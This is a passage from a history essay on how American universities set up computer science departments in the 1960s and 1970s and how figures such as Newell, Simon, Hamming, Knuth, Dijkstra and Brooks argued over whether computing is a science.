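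The department began on 1 January 1965, and Forsythe gave up the centre that year. His widow did not think he minded, because the department was "where his love was". While he ran both units, disagreements between them had been, as McCorduck put it, George talking to George. The split was harder for the staff, and some at the centre resented the computer scientists as dreamers who knew nothing about keeping a machine running. McCorduck, who was then secretary to the centre's new head, Edward Feigenbaum, remembered a picnic that only one of the two groups could attend. Forsythe hated leaving anybody out, and he asked her which one she was coming as. Purdue's centre and department separated three years later and, according to Rice and Rosen, stayed on friendly terms.

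### Carnegie's alliance

At the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, now Carnegie Mellon University, the mathematicians were less of an obstacle because Alan Perlis headed their department. Perlis had also headed the computation centre since 1956. Carnegie Mellon describes the centre as a joint undertaking of professors from business, psychology, electrical engineering and mathematics. *Silver Anniversary* (Spice, 2014) credits him with teaching the first programming course for freshmen in the United States, in 1958. He was head of mathematics by September 1961, according to *Alan J. Perlis*, an entry in the Ershov Archive, the papers of the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Ershov.

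Carnegie started its interdisciplinary doctorate, Systems and Communication Sciences, in the same year. Its first two graduates, Jerome Feldman and Ralph London, finished in June 1964 and took their degrees through mathematics. Stanford's early students were in a similar position. Cleve Moler, for instance, wrote his thesis in numerical analysis and received a mathematics degree because there was no other department to award one. But Carnegie students could know from the start that the head of mathematics considered computing a proper subject for a doctorate.

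Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought to Carnegie a kind of computing that had never been part of mathematics. Simon was an organisation theorist in the business school. Newell had come to work with him in 1955 from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, where he had studied how groups of people solve problems. *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg, 1991) records how this work led him to computers. Newell had set up small experiments in which four people had to solve a problem by passing messages. His volunteers included the logician Stephen Kleene and the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out what everyone ought to do and did it without communicating.

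Newell concluded that he needed situations too complicated for anybody to work out beforehand. He and a RAND programmer, Cliff Shaw, used early IBM equipment to simulate the radar screens of an air-defence centre, and crews worked at them eight hours a day for up to a month. Newell said that he had "never done any numerical computing" in his whole life. In November 1954, a talk about a computer that could recognise simple patterns convinced him that computers could process symbols of any kind. By 1956 he, Simon and Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic.

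This history made Carnegie's case easier to argue than Stanford's. Forsythe had to explain why a subject that had grown out of numerical analysis should leave mathematics. Work on a simulated radar crew was clearly not numerical analysis, and the business school and the psychologists already had a stake in the research. Newell became a professor in 1961, according to SNAC's *Newell, Allen*. In *Allen Newell*, Feigenbaum counts him among the department's founders and stresses how much he cared about building institutions.

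The alliance lacked a building and permanent posts of its own, and Richard K. Mellon, of the Pittsburgh banking family, paid for both. Physics Today's *New computer department* (1965) reported how Carnegie expected to spend his $5 million:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| A 60,000-square-foot building for research and education | $2,000,000 |
| Research on computers and their applications, over five years | $1,250,000 |
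| A new advanced computer | $1,000,000 |
| Endowment of a named professorship | $750,000 |

The total would have covered fifty years of pay for the staff that Purdue's committee had in mind in 1959. The research money came to $250,000 a year and would run out in 1970, so the department would need other sponsors by then. The professorship was permanent, and Simon later held a Richard King Mellon professorship of computer science and psychology that may have been this one.

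Physics Today called the new unit a Department of Computer and Information Sciences, though Carnegie soon settled on "computer science". It would admit only graduate students at first and expected to add undergraduate programmes within a few years, but Spice dates the undergraduate programme to 1989. Mellon's money may partly explain the delay, since a department with a donor and research sponsors did not need to teach many undergraduates to justify its budget. Purdue's computer scientists had from the start offered a programming course to students in other departments.

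### Hiring, examinations and money

Computing people most urgently wanted the power to hire, and they sought it in different ways. Conte could recruit from his first day, but his budget belonged to the division. Forsythe could find people and bring them in as visitors, but while he was in the mathematics department, he needed the mathematicians to agree to any permanent post. Perlis represented both computing and mathematics in that negotiation. The Mellon professorship then gave computing at Carnegie a post that it did not have to get from another department.

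Having a separate department made the clearest difference to examinations. Stanford's new department began setting qualifying examinations in 1965 (Liang, 1979, *Qualifying Examinations in Computer Science, 1965-1978*). They came to cover six areas: programming languages and systems, artificial intelligence, numerical analysis, computer design, the theory of computation and the analysis of algorithms. Numerical analysis, which had brought Forsythe to Stanford, was now only one of these. Forsythe included the examination syllabuses as an appendix to *A university's educational program in computer science*, where he argued that a North American university could achieve the aims of computer science education only through a department.

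The effect seems to have been quick. Stanford's first two doctorates in computer science, in 1966, went to William McKeeman, who wrote about the design of programming languages, and Raj Reddy, who worked on speech recognition. Purdue produced its first doctorate in systems three years later. The comparison is imperfect, because McKeeman had been at Stanford since at least 1962 and Forsythe had made a point of hiring people who could supervise such topics. But the difference is what one would expect if Rice and Rosen were right about the mathematics examinations.

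None of the three departments was as financially secure as an older one. Purdue's had no budget of its own for seven years. Stanford's got some of its early money from the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Science Foundation, according to Miller (1979), in *Oral history interview with William F. Miller*. Miller had withdrawn from the search for Purdue's first head and joined Stanford's department when it opened. Forsythe kept writing memos to show how many students Stanford's department taught for the money the university gave it. He also envied the law, business and medical schools, whose graduates had become rich enough to donate. Computer science was too new to have such graduates, and Carnegie got around this by finding a donor who had never studied the subject.

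All three departments also depended on an ally in a senior post. Haas became dean of the school to which Purdue moved its mathematical sciences, Bowker was a dean at Stanford, and Perlis ran mathematics at Carnegie. It is hard to say what would have happened without them, but Golub attributed at least part of the departments' success simply to the expansion of the 1960s. New fields were competing more for new posts than for existing ones. Stanford created a department of operations research shortly after it created one for computer science. Until then, George Dantzig, a leading figure in operations research, held his post in computer science because no other department suited him better.

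### Who was first

Purdue says that it had the first computer science department in the United States, and it probably did, if programmes inside other departments don't count. London, in *Who Earned First Computer Science Ph.D.?*, searched for every American department or programme founded before 1966 and found no older computer science department. But Pennsylvania's graduate group in computer and information sciences, inside electrical engineering, was three years older than Purdue's department. The University of Michigan had run a graduate programme in communication sciences since 1957, and John Holland took a doctorate there in 1959. Golub said that he had come to Stanford from "a computer science department" at the University of Illinois, but Illinois had no department of that name until 1964. He had worked in its digital computer laboratory, which was evidently enough like a department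 for him to remember it as one.

London counted a doctorate as computer science only if the field or the department had "computer science" in its name, since it would be nearly impossible to decide which older theses were really about the subject. By that rule, the first two recipients were Sister Mary Kenneth Keller, at Wisconsin, and Irving Tang, at Washington University in St. Louis, who both graduated on 7 June 1965. Wisconsin's department was then eleven months old, so Keller must have done much of her work before it existed. Purdue, which had the first department, awarded its first doctorates a year later, and these may not strictly meet the rule because Purdue did not name a department on the degree. The rule also excludes the two Carnegie students, including London, who took their doctorates through mathematics in June 1964.

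## Engineering schools and European universities that took other routes

Lotfi Zadeh became chairman of electrical engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1963, the year after Purdue opened its computer science department, and he wanted computer science to grow inside engineering. He was an unlikely person to lead the effort, since his field was systems theory and he said in 1992 that he still didn't use a computer. But in a 1950 article on "thinking machines" for a Columbia University engineering magazine, he had predicted that mathematical logic would become as important to graduate engineers as complex variables. According to Seising and Tabacchi's *The webbed emergence of fuzzy sets and computer science education*, his first action as chairman was to send a memo asking his colleagues to make computer science their highest priority. Some influential professors objected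 strongly.

Computer scientists at Purdue and Stanford had wanted to escape the mathematicians' examinations and their veto over appointments. They might have managed this without their own department if they had found a more sympathetic host, an arrangement that several universities tried.

### The engineers' case

In a 1965 article, *Electrical Engineering at the Crossroads*, Zadeh blamed his own profession for the pressure to set up separate departments. He wrote that many electrical engineering departments had been slow to respond to the demand for computer specialists and unwilling to make real changes to their courses.

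His remedy was to let students specialise. In the 1930s and 1940s electrical engineering had covered a few closely related subjects, so one set of required courses suited nearly everybody. By 1965 it covered three broad areas with only a small common core. Berkeley therefore offered separate programmes in electronics, systems and computer sciences, plus a general one.

The National Science Foundation funded a committee to encourage similar changes across the country. The committee, called COSINE (Computer Sciences in Electrical Engineering), began work in September 1965, according to *Cosine survey of electrical engineering departments* (Sloan, Coates and McCluskey, 1973). Its members included Zadeh and engineers from MIT, Princeton, Stanford, IBM and Bell Telephone Laboratories.

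The COSINE Committee set out its case in March 1968 in *Computer science in electrical engineering*. Most branches of science only used computers, but electrical engineers also conceived, designed and built them. They were used to analysing how a system behaves, whether its variables are voltages or something else, which is much of what a computer scientist does. Electrical engineering departments already had professors and laboratories, while a new department would have to start from almost nothing.

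The best argument for keeping hardware and software together is the committee's proposed order of courses. Students would first learn the principles of programming, including recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, and then study how a machine is organised. A recursive procedure needs somewhere to keep track of its unfinished calls, which a designer can provide in software or hardware. A student who already understands the problem can compare the two solutions. The committee hoped that this order would put the conventional machine "in a less sacred light" and lead students to consider alternatives. If two departments divided the material, neither would be responsible for teaching how hardware and software are connected.

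The committee said it would be unreasonable to equate the computer sciences with electrical engineering or to treat them as part of it. The emphasis in computing was moving from hardware to software, while many or most engineering departments still concentrated on continuous signals and devices. Changing that would require new textbooks and skills, and professors would have to give up some entrenched attitudes. The committee took no position on which department should own which courses, and it expected engineers to cooperate with computer science departments where these existed. It made a good case for teaching computer science in engineering schools, but not for teaching it only there.

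Zadeh's flexible curriculum let the three areas of electrical engineering share a department, but it also weakened the argument for keeping them together. If the areas had little in common, a compiler writer might have no more to discuss with a specialist in plasmas than with a mathematician.

Students who took computer science as an engineering degree also had to study a lot outside computing. The MIT programme that the committee printed as an example required 48 of its 360 credit hours in physics, 12 in chemistry and 42 in courses wholly about computing. Two further courses mixed computation with circuits and systems, and students could use their 102 hours of electives to learn more computing. Berkeley's programme required 23 hours of circuits, electronics and linear systems in the third year, compared with 17 hours of computing courses over the last two years. This was a reasonable preparation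 for designing computers, but much of it was of little use to somebody who wanted to write compilers. Purdue's systems students had a more serious version of this problem with mathematics.

Electrical engineering departments changed quickly once they started. *The Impact of the COSINE Committee on the Undergraduate Electrical Engineering Curriculum* (1974) describes them as lagging behind other engineering departments in computer courses in the early 1960s. But in February 1971, 87 of the 203 departments that answered a COSINE Committee survey offered an undergraduate option or programme in computer engineering, and 35 more were planning one for the following year. It is hard to say how much the committee contributed to this change, since student demand was growing anyway.

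In 1968 the COSINE Committee had promised students a competence in computer science comparable to what they would get from a computer science department. By 1971 it was counting programmes in "computer engineering", a name which suggests that many departments had settled for the part of the subject closest to their existing work. They could do that even where computer science had its own department. The task force behind the committee's *An Undergraduate Electrical Engineering Course on Computer Organization* (1968) included professors from Stanford and Carnegie, which both had computer science departments.

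### Berkeley's two departments

Berkeley tried to satisfy both sides. According to the University of California Academic Senate, Zadeh's department had become Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences by the time he stepped down as chairman in 1968. Around the same time, the university set up a separate Department of Computer Science in its College of Letters and Science, which covers the sciences and the humanities.

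Zadeh defended this arrangement in 1968. He thought computer science was not yet a unified field, and paraphrased Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who had said that parts of it were the purest of mathematics and parts the dirtiest of engineering. Zadeh thought logicians and numerical analysts would find it hard to share a department with hardware designers and systems programmers. Berkeley had therefore divided the subject into two overlapping parts that differed mainly in emphasis.

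Zadeh described such a subject using his theory of fuzzy sets, published in 1965. An ordinary set either contains a thing or doesn't, but a fuzzy set can contain it to any degree from 0 to 1. Zadeh put programming languages in computer science to degree 1, automata theory (the study of abstract machines) to degree 0.8 and mathematical logic to degree 0.6. The degrees didn't have to add up to 1 across fields, so automata theory could also belong to system theory to degree 0.8. He admitted that the numbers were his own impression of the current consensus. They were a sensible way to describe a field without sharp edges, but not much help in deciding which department should hire specialists in a shared subject such as automata theory.

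Richard Karp moved to Berkeley in the autumn of 1968, after nine years at IBM, because he had heard about the new computer science department there. In ACM's *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview*, he recalled that the engineers had a computer science section of 12 to 15 professors. The new department was small and tried to distinguish itself by closer ties to the social sciences and humanities.

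Berkeley did have students with such interests. *A Relatively Recent History* (Humphreys, 2024) describes the university's early women doctoral graduates in the two fields. Carol Ziegler finished in 1972 with a thesis on teaching algebra by computer, and Faye Duchin in 1973 with a simulation of rent control in the city of Berkeley. Still, Karp thought the departments had only very superficial differences and were duplicating each other. Many professors became bitter, and some made personal innuendos about their rivals.

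The university's administration ended the rivalry by merging the new department into the engineers' one. Humphreys dates the merger to 1973, and Computing Research News' *Berkeley Computer Science Division Celebrates 30th Anniversary* (2004) dates the resulting division to the academic year 1973–74. The merger moved the computer scientists from Letters and Science into the college of engineering. Ernest Kuh, who had chaired the engineers' department from 1968 to 1972, became the college's dean in 1973, according to CITRIS's *Professor Ernest Kuh*.

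Karp became head of the new Computer Science Division, and his main job was to get people past their grudges, which he thought most were ready to give up. The division was supposed to have some autonomy, but nobody defined how much. The department chairman during Karp's first year understood the need for it and gave him room. Forsythe's division at Stanford had relied on the same kind of goodwill. When Karp's interviewer, himself a Berkeley professor, remarked decades later that the division's autonomy was still fuzzy, Karp agreed.

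Berkeley's research reputation doesn't seem to have suffered from any of this. Seven winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, attended the division's anniversary in 2004, four as alumni and three as past or present professors. The division can't take credit for all of them, because one of the alumni, Niklaus Wirth, was already teaching at Stanford by early 1964 and so must have trained at Berkeley before it had any computer science department. The separate department's clearest achievement was attracting Karp. The merger also didn't force every student into an engineering degree. As late as 2022–23, according to UC Berkeley's *Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences*, the department offered computer science both as part of an engineering degree and as a bachelor of arts in Letters and Science.

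### MIT decides against a split

MIT never set up a separate computer science department. Electrical engineering was its largest department, with more than 100 professors, 600 undergraduates and 400 graduate students, according to the letter announcing Louis Smullin as its head (MIT, 1966). Smullin was a radar and microwave engineer, but he built up the computing side. Joel Moses, a later head quoted by MIT News, credited him with appointing the first two associate heads, one for electrical science and one for computer science. MIT EECS's *Departmental History* dates both appointments to 1971. Robert Fano was the first associate head for computer science.

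The question of whether to split the department came to a head in 1974. New engineering departments had often grown out of old ones, as aeronautics had grown out of mechanical engineering, and some professors thought computer science should now separate in the same way. Penfield (1990), who was then about to become an associate head, recalled in *The Electron and the Bit* that he had wanted the department to stay together.

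Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist, was one of the most articulate defenders of this view. He and his allies expected the two fields to move closer together because people's ability to deal with complexity was the main limit on both. An idea that helped engineers manage a complicated program might therefore help them with a complicated circuit, or vice versa. Penfield's best later example was MIT's work on very-large-scale integration, putting huge numbers of components on one chip.

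The supporters of a split eventually realised that they lacked broad support. Moses polled the professors on a new name, and "Electrical Engineering and Computer Science" won by a large margin. The department's chronology dates the decision to stay together to 1974 and the new name to 1975, though Penfield's account implies that the name also changed in 1974. Dertouzos, a keen woodworker, made a cane to mark the occasion and set a piece of amber and half a quarter into one end. The Greek word for amber is *elektron*, and half a quarter is a bit because a quarter is two bits in American slang. Each department head passed the cane on to the next.

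Penfield wrote in 1990 that events had confirmed the wisdom of the decision. He had argued for the outcome and was by then head of the department, so he was unlikely to say otherwise, but the record mostly supports him. MIT awarded its first bachelor's degrees in computer science and engineering in 1975. A brochure from the MIT Lab for Computer Science (1975) describes Albert Meyer, a theorist of computation, as chairman of the department's graduate computer science committee, so computer scientists had a strong say over their own students. Moses, the associate head for computer science, became head of the whole department in 1981 and held the post for eight years.

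MIT's computer scientists gave up some independence because they had to agree with the engineers on hiring and money. They also got an undergraduate degree named for computer science later than Purdue did. In return, they got a share of a very large department. Penfield thought mergers at other universities often failed to bring the two groups together because each had its own traditions by then. MIT avoided this problem by never separating them, though it still needed to give each side its own leaders. In 2020 it reorganised the department into three overlapping units for electrical engineering, computer science, and artificial intelligence and decision making.

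### Harvard's missing posts

Harvard kept computing in its Division of Engineering and Applied Physics, where it had much less autonomy. A computer scientist who studied there and joined the staff in 1974 recalled in Harvard Magazine that most of his contemporaries took their degrees in applied mathematics, mathematics or physics. Despite Aiken's work, Harvard had fallen behind in computer hardware by 1960, and a part-time instructor from a local company, Bolt Beranek and Newman, taught hardware design.

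Permanent posts were the biggest weakness. Ivan Sutherland, a pioneer of computer graphics, had tenure but stayed only from 1965 to 1968. Oettinger turned to national security in the 1970s. That left Thomas Cheatham, who worked on programming languages and had no doctorate himself. He supervised 36 doctoral theses, partly because he had the most research money.

Harvard's popular introductory course was also vulnerable. In 1968 William Bossert, a mathematical biologist, started a computing course for students of all subjects. It drew 350 students in its first year, too many for the lecture hall, so he gave each lecture twice. The course ended in the late 1970s, when Harvard replaced its general education programme with a core curriculum that did not include computing. Students instead had to pass a programming test, which they hated. A computer science department might not have saved the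 course, but its chairman could have argued for it. Harvard had no undergraduate degree in computer science until 1982, when the professor who had first proposed one, by then tenured, tried again.

Some of the research was still excellent. Sheila Greibach's thesis became one of the founding works of theoretical computer science, and Sutherland's group built the first virtual-reality system. When the US Defense Department held a competition in 1977–78 to design a new programming language, former Harvard students led three of the four competing teams. These examples show that a few good supervisors with funding could produce important work without a department. However, they come from a reunion of people who had done well, so we can't tell from them how many students gave up or went elsewhere.

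Neither Harvard nor MIT had a separate computer science department, so the lack of one can't explain the difference between them. MIT also had a far larger engineering school, which makes it hard to isolate a single cause. The most plausible explanation is that MIT gave its computer scientists many of the powers of a department, including a named leader and their own degree, while computer science at Harvard depended on a few people who could leave or change their interests.

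### Britain and West Germany

The University of Cambridge introduced a diploma in computing in 1953, nine years before Purdue opened the first computer science department in the United States. Manchester also set up a department, and the West German state funded programmes in *Informatik*, the German name for computer science.

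## The argument over whether computing is a science

By 1967 American universities had put computing in mathematics divisions, engineering schools and departments of its own, and people still asked its professors whether computer science existed. Newell, Perlis and Simon (1967), all at Carnegie, answered in *What is Computer Science?*, a short letter to the journal *Science*. They wrote that wherever there are phenomena, there can be a science to describe and explain them. Botany is the study of plants, and astronomy is the study of stars. Since there are computers, they concluded, computer science is the study of computers.

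The premise is weak because it allows a science of anything that exists. Cars also exist, so the Harvard engineer who later brought up automotive science could have accepted every step of the argument. Newell, Perlis and Simon added that the phenomena surrounding computers are "varied, complex, rich", but they gave no examples to persuade a sceptic. Most of their case therefore depends on their replies to six objections.

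### Whether artificial things have laws

The most philosophical objection was that only natural phenomena can have a science. Computers are artificial, the argument went, so they are whatever people make them, obey no fixed laws, and leave nothing to explain. The three professors replied that people were already describing and explaining computers every day, and that the objection would also rule out the chemistry of silicones, the physics of superconductivity, and the study of hybrid corn.

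The examples show that people can study artificial things scientifically, but they answer the rest of the objection less well. Chemists choose which silicone to make, but they don't choose how silicon bonds with oxygen, and the laws governing that bond held before anybody made a silicone. A sceptic could say that a computer's circuits also follow laws that belong to physics, but that a program only does what its author told it to. Superconductivity is also an odd example, since physicists discovered it in very cold metal rather than designing it.

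The appeal to daily practice is weaker still, because people explain the rules of chess every day and chess is not a science. The letter needed a regularity that no computer designer had chosen or could remove, such as the growth of search in chess programs. If each position allows 30 moves, a program that looks six moves ahead by trying every move must examine 30<sup>6</sup>, or 729 million, sequences, however well its author writes it. But this is a fact of arithmetic, so using it to show that computing had laws would have made computing look like mathematics.

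In *Shifting Identities in Computing*, a history of these debates, Tedre and Denning (2017) report that most critics of the letter held on to the objection about artificial things. The objection irritated Simon so much that he wrote *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) to show that established sciences already studied things people had made.

A related objection was that nobody had defined "computer" properly and that its meaning would change. Newell, Perlis and Simon answered this well by pointing out that other fields had survived changes in their subject matter. Astronomy did not originally include interstellar gas, physics did not include radioactivity, and mathematics was once the science of quantity.

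### Computers and thermometers

Many scientists thought of the computer as an instrument, like a thermometer. Biologists use electron microscopes, but how those microscopes work is a special topic in physics. The letter replied that the computer is so new and complex that no other science covers its behaviour, and that studying it leads to further study of computers rather than to another field.

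This is the most important of the six replies because it is the only one that distinguishes computers from thermometers and cars. It is also plausible. To explain why a shared computer slows sharply when the fortieth user starts work, one has to find out how its programs compete for memory and the processor. The explanation involves the mathematics of queues and electronics, but much of it concerns how people have written the programs.

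However, the reply describes what other fields were doing in 1967, and those fields could change. Lotfi Zadeh was urging electrical engineers to take up these same subjects. The reply shows that someone should study computers for their own sake, but it leaves open whether engineers could do it.

### Mathematics, electronics or engineering

Newell, Perlis and Simon answered the charge that computing was a branch of electronics, mathematics or psychology by saying that phenomena define the focus of a science and not its boundaries. Biochemistry overlaps with biology and chemistry without replacing either. They conceded that many phenomena of computers also belong to other sciences, but said no single existing science covers them all.

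No other science covers all of computing, but that doesn't show that computing is a science of its own. No single science covers hospitals either, and a university can study them well by having doctors, economists and architects work together. Computing's overlap with other fields neither rules out nor establishes that it is a separate science.

They were more cautious about engineering. Computers belong to both science and engineering, they said, as electricity belongs to physics and to electrical engineering, and time would tell how people should specialise. The comparison is fair, but physics and electrical engineering are separate departments, so a dean who followed it might have set up one department for the science of computers and another for building them. Berkeley's experience with two departments was not encouraging.

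The remaining objection came from supporters of the field, who said that it studied algorithms, not computers. The letter's first answer was that the founders of the Association for Computing Machinery had shown deep insight in naming it after the machines. This worked as a joke but was a weak argument, since most of the members who voted in 1965 had wanted a name without "Machinery" in it. The second answer was that "computers" meant "living computers", meaning the hardware, the programs and everything that goes with them. This settled the objection by definition, and anyone who wanted to study algorithms could accept it without changing what they did.

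The letter also doesn't discuss departments, and a subject can be a science without having one. Forsythe argued the same year that only a department could achieve the field's educational aims. His claim was about how universities work, and it would hold equally well if computing were a kind of engineering. He was less interested in a definition than in the question "What can be automated?", which he considered one of the most inspiring of the age.

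According to Tedre and Denning, people in computing quoted the letter widely, but other departments received it poorly. Their reaction may not have mattered much. Carnegie already had its department and Mellon's money when the letter appeared. Within about twenty years after the first department opened, more than 100 departments in the United States and Canada were awarding doctorates.

### Hamming's case for engineering

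Richard Hamming worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories and had no university department to defend. His 1968 Turing Award lecture, *One Man's View of Computer Science* (Hamming, 1969), distinguished science from engineering, though he admitted the distinction was arbitrary. He said science is concerned with what is possible, while engineering is concerned with choosing, from many possible ways, one that meets economic and practical aims that are often badly stated. People in computing needed a compiler that worked and didn't take too long to write, and rarely needed to know whether one could exist. Hamming thought "computer engineering" would be a more accurate name for the field, but he would not have adopted it because people were too likely to misunderstand it.

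Hamming's other reason was that computer science departments would need a great deal of money, and society pays more willingly for practical results than for what it considers amusing games. He therefore wanted the field to avoid looking like pure mathematics and to judge its work by experience in the real world. This is boundary work much like Tyndall's, except that Hamming told his audience why he was describing the field this way. He also repeated Forsythe's complaint that officials in Washington considered computer science a part of applied mathematics and asked mathematicians for advice about its grants.

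The need for money can't show that computing is engineering. The state of software, which a friend of Hamming's called "ad hoc-ery", gave him better evidence. He had seen compilers of 50,000 words later rewritten in about 5,000. He said that Newton had stood on the shoulders of giants, but people in computing stood on each other's feet. Employers told him that computer science graduates could not finish a job on time and wrote clever programs that did not really work.

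These complaints fit a field that was neither good engineering nor much of a science yet, and Hamming wanted it to improve as both. He said it desperately needed relevant theories. Hamming, who had a doctorate in pure mathematics, concluded with some regret that it was better for students to learn too much mathematics than too little, even though this would exclude people like some of those who had built the field.

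### Knuth's algorithms

In *Computer Science and Its Relation to Mathematics*, Donald Knuth (1974) preferred to describe the field as the study of algorithms, a definition the Carnegie professors had tried to include within their own in their 1967 letter. An algorithm is a precise sequence of rules for producing a specified output from a given input in a finite number of steps. Knuth agreed with the professors that there was more to computers than algorithms, but he thought algorithms were the core that held the subject together and would still be worth studying if computers stopped changing.

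The definition makes it easy to answer people who don't believe in a science of machines, because algorithms are abstract. It also hands the subject to the mathematicians, who had studied algorithms before anybody else did. Knuth's answer to this was a story. The greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, and there is an old method for finding it. Knuth had learned of a theorem that implied that two square matrices of whole numbers also have a kind of greatest common divisor, and he wanted to know how to calculate it. At a conference he asked the mathematician H. B. Mann, who gave him the correct answer at once:

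*RA* + *RB* = *RD*

Here *A* and *B* are the two matrices, *D* is the divisor, and *R* is the set of all whole-number matrices of that size. *RA* is the set of all matrices one can get by multiplying a member of *R* by *A*. To find *D* from the formula, Knuth would have had to construct two infinite sets, add them, and search through infinitely many matrices for one that matched. The formula was rigorous and very short, but he couldn't compute anything with it. His student Michael Fredman later worked out a method Knuth could use.

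Knuth concluded that neither field is part of the other. Mathematicians deal more with theorems, infinite processes and fixed relationships, and computer scientists more with algorithms, finite constructions and things that change. The story is good evidence that the two groups want different kinds of answer, but weaker evidence that they study different subjects. Euclid's method for ordinary numbers has been part of mathematics for more than two thousand years, and there is no obvious reason why Fredman's couldn't become part of it too. The difference in the answers they want would still matter to a young researcher whose colleagues had to decide whether a better method counted as a result.

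A mathematician friend of Knuth's offered to recognise computer science once it had 1,000 deep theorems. Knuth wanted to count algorithms too, perhaps 500 theorems and 500 algorithms, but admitted that people had found only about 50 deep results, which he blamed on the field's youth. Others wanted computing to be more mathematical than Knuth did, and Tedre and Denning count John McCarthy among those who wanted it to be a purely deductive science.

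Defining computer science as the study of algorithms tended to leave out the work of people who designed operating systems, databases and graphics. These designers spent their time weighing speed against cost or memory, and they often had no precise specification against which anyone could prove their work correct.

### Programs as experiments

Knuth thought that computer science resembles mathematics because it deals with man-made laws that people can prove, whereas nobody ever knows a natural law for certain. Newell and Simon took the opposite view in their own Turing Award lecture, given in October 1975 and published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They held that every new machine or program is an experiment, because its builder watches it run to answer a question about nature.

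In "Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry: Symbols and Search" (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon compared computer science to astronomy and geology, which also have their own ways of observing things. They argued that an experiment in computing need not be a laboratory trial with hundreds of repetitions. If a researcher writes a program to prove theorems and hopes it will avoid searching an impossible number of steps, a few runs are enough to show that it doesn't. The researcher can then look inside the program to see what went wrong and write a better one.

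Newell and Simon also proposed a law, which the 1967 letter had lacked. Their physical symbol system hypothesis states that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. Such a system is a machine that holds patterns, combines them into larger expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. The expressions can stand for objects or for processes that the machine can carry out. Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which is short and rather vague but guides research.

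Newell and Simon insisted that their physical symbol system hypothesis could be false. The claim of necessity is fairly easy to test in principle, because one intelligent system that isn't a physical symbol system would refute it. The claim of sufficiency is harder to test, because it applies only to systems that are large enough and organised in the right way, so a defender can always blame a failure on size or organisation. Even if the hypothesis were true, it would be a law about intelligence, which psychologists could claim as well as computer scientists.

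It is also doubtful whether every program is an experiment. Nobody learns anything from a payroll program that works as expected. Newell and Simon partly allowed for this by saying that people build programs for many reasons, including economic ones, and that basic scientists build them to discover new phenomena. But then whether a program is an experiment depends on why somebody wrote it and what they did with the result.

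### Three ways to study a sorted list

An example can show what each side would want to know about a task. Suppose an office has a program that puts 1,000 different names in alphabetical order by comparing two names at a time.

A mathematician would ask how few comparisons any such program could manage with. The names can arrive in 1,000! different orders, which means 1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1, and the program has to tell them all apart. Each comparison has two possible results, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> orders. The program therefore needs

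2<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 1,000!

which means at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. This limit applies even to methods that nobody has thought of yet. A simple method is to take each name in turn and move it back past the earlier names until it reaches its place, which can take 499,500 comparisons. Another method sorts each half of the list separately and then merges the halves. It never needs more than 8,977, so there is very little left to gain.

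An engineer would want to know how the office will use the sorting program. Merge sort usually needs extra memory, which the machine may not have. The simple method is easier to write and easier for the next programmer to repair. If the office sorts its list once a week and then waits an hour for the printer, nobody will notice the difference in speed.

An empirical scientist would ask what happens when people sort real lists. Perhaps most offices start with last week's list, which is already in order except for a couple of new names. On a list that is completely in order, the simple method needs only 999 comparisons. The scientist could predict that the simple method will beat merging on most office files, then test the prediction by timing both programs on files from fifty offices. No proof could settle this in advance because the answer depends on how offices keep their records.

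If the prediction came true, the mathematician could help explain it by showing that the simple method never takes more than 999 comparisons plus one for every pair of names in the wrong order, so it needs few comparisons when the list is nearly sorted. The engineer could then write a program that checks how nearly sorted a list is before choosing a method. All three would be studying the same thing, and each would do better work with the others' help.

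### The 1989 settlement

A committee eventually made this kind of cooperation the official view. In 1985 the ACM appointed a task force on the core of computer science, following discussions among the heads of departments that awarded doctorates. Denning, Comer and colleagues (1989), in *Computing as a Discipline*, reported that the field has three ways of working:

- Theory comes from mathematics. Researchers define their objects, propose a relationship between them, try to prove it, and interpret the result.
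- Abstraction comes from the natural sciences. Researchers form a hypothesis, build a model that makes a prediction, collect data from an experiment, and analyse them.
- Design comes from engineering. Engineers state what a system is for, specify it, build it, and test it.

The report concluded that in computing these are so entangled that it is "irrational to say that any one is fundamental". It also found no fundamental difference between the core material of computer science and that of computer engineering. Its short definition of computing was the systematic study of algorithmic processes that describe and transform information, including their theory, design, efficiency and application. Its basic question was "What can be (efficiently) automated?", which adds "efficiently" to Forsythe's question.

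The task force thought the 1967 definition was a good starting point, but said that too many people found it circular and that it seemed flippant to outsiders. It divided computing into nine areas, from algorithms to communication between people and computers, and described the theory, abstraction and design in each. Finding all three in every area is weaker evidence that they belong together than it seems, because the task force counted a subject as an area only if it had a substantial theoretical part, significant abstractions and important design problems.

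Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist at the University of Texas, criticised the report in *A few comments on "Computing as a Discipline"* (1989). He said that he had worked in mathematics, natural science and engineering and did not recognise the report's account of any of them. He objected to the assumption that everybody works by repeated correction, writing that Beethoven composed like that but Mozart did not. He also thought the report understated how little some parts of the field had to do with each other. His main complaint was that comparisons with older disciplines were too shallow to help, because the computer was a radical novelty.

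Dijkstra guessed that the members of the task force had needed to please each other. They probably had, and that also made the report useful, because a department of logicians, chip designers and people who studied users could accept it without excluding any of them. The report works better as a compromise between these groups than as a theory of what computing is.

### Brooks's toolsmiths

Frederick Brooks helped choose the name "computer science" for his department at the University of North Carolina, but came to think it was a mistake. He first argued this in 1977, and repeated the argument in nearly the same words in *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II* (Brooks, 1996), on receiving an award named after Allen Newell. Brooks distinguished scientists from engineers by their purposes rather than their daily work, since high-energy physicists may spend most of their time building apparatus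 and spacecraft engineers may spend most of theirs studying materials. In his view, scientists build in order to study, while engineers study in order to build. Computer scientists make computers, algorithms and software for other people to use, so he called them toolsmiths.

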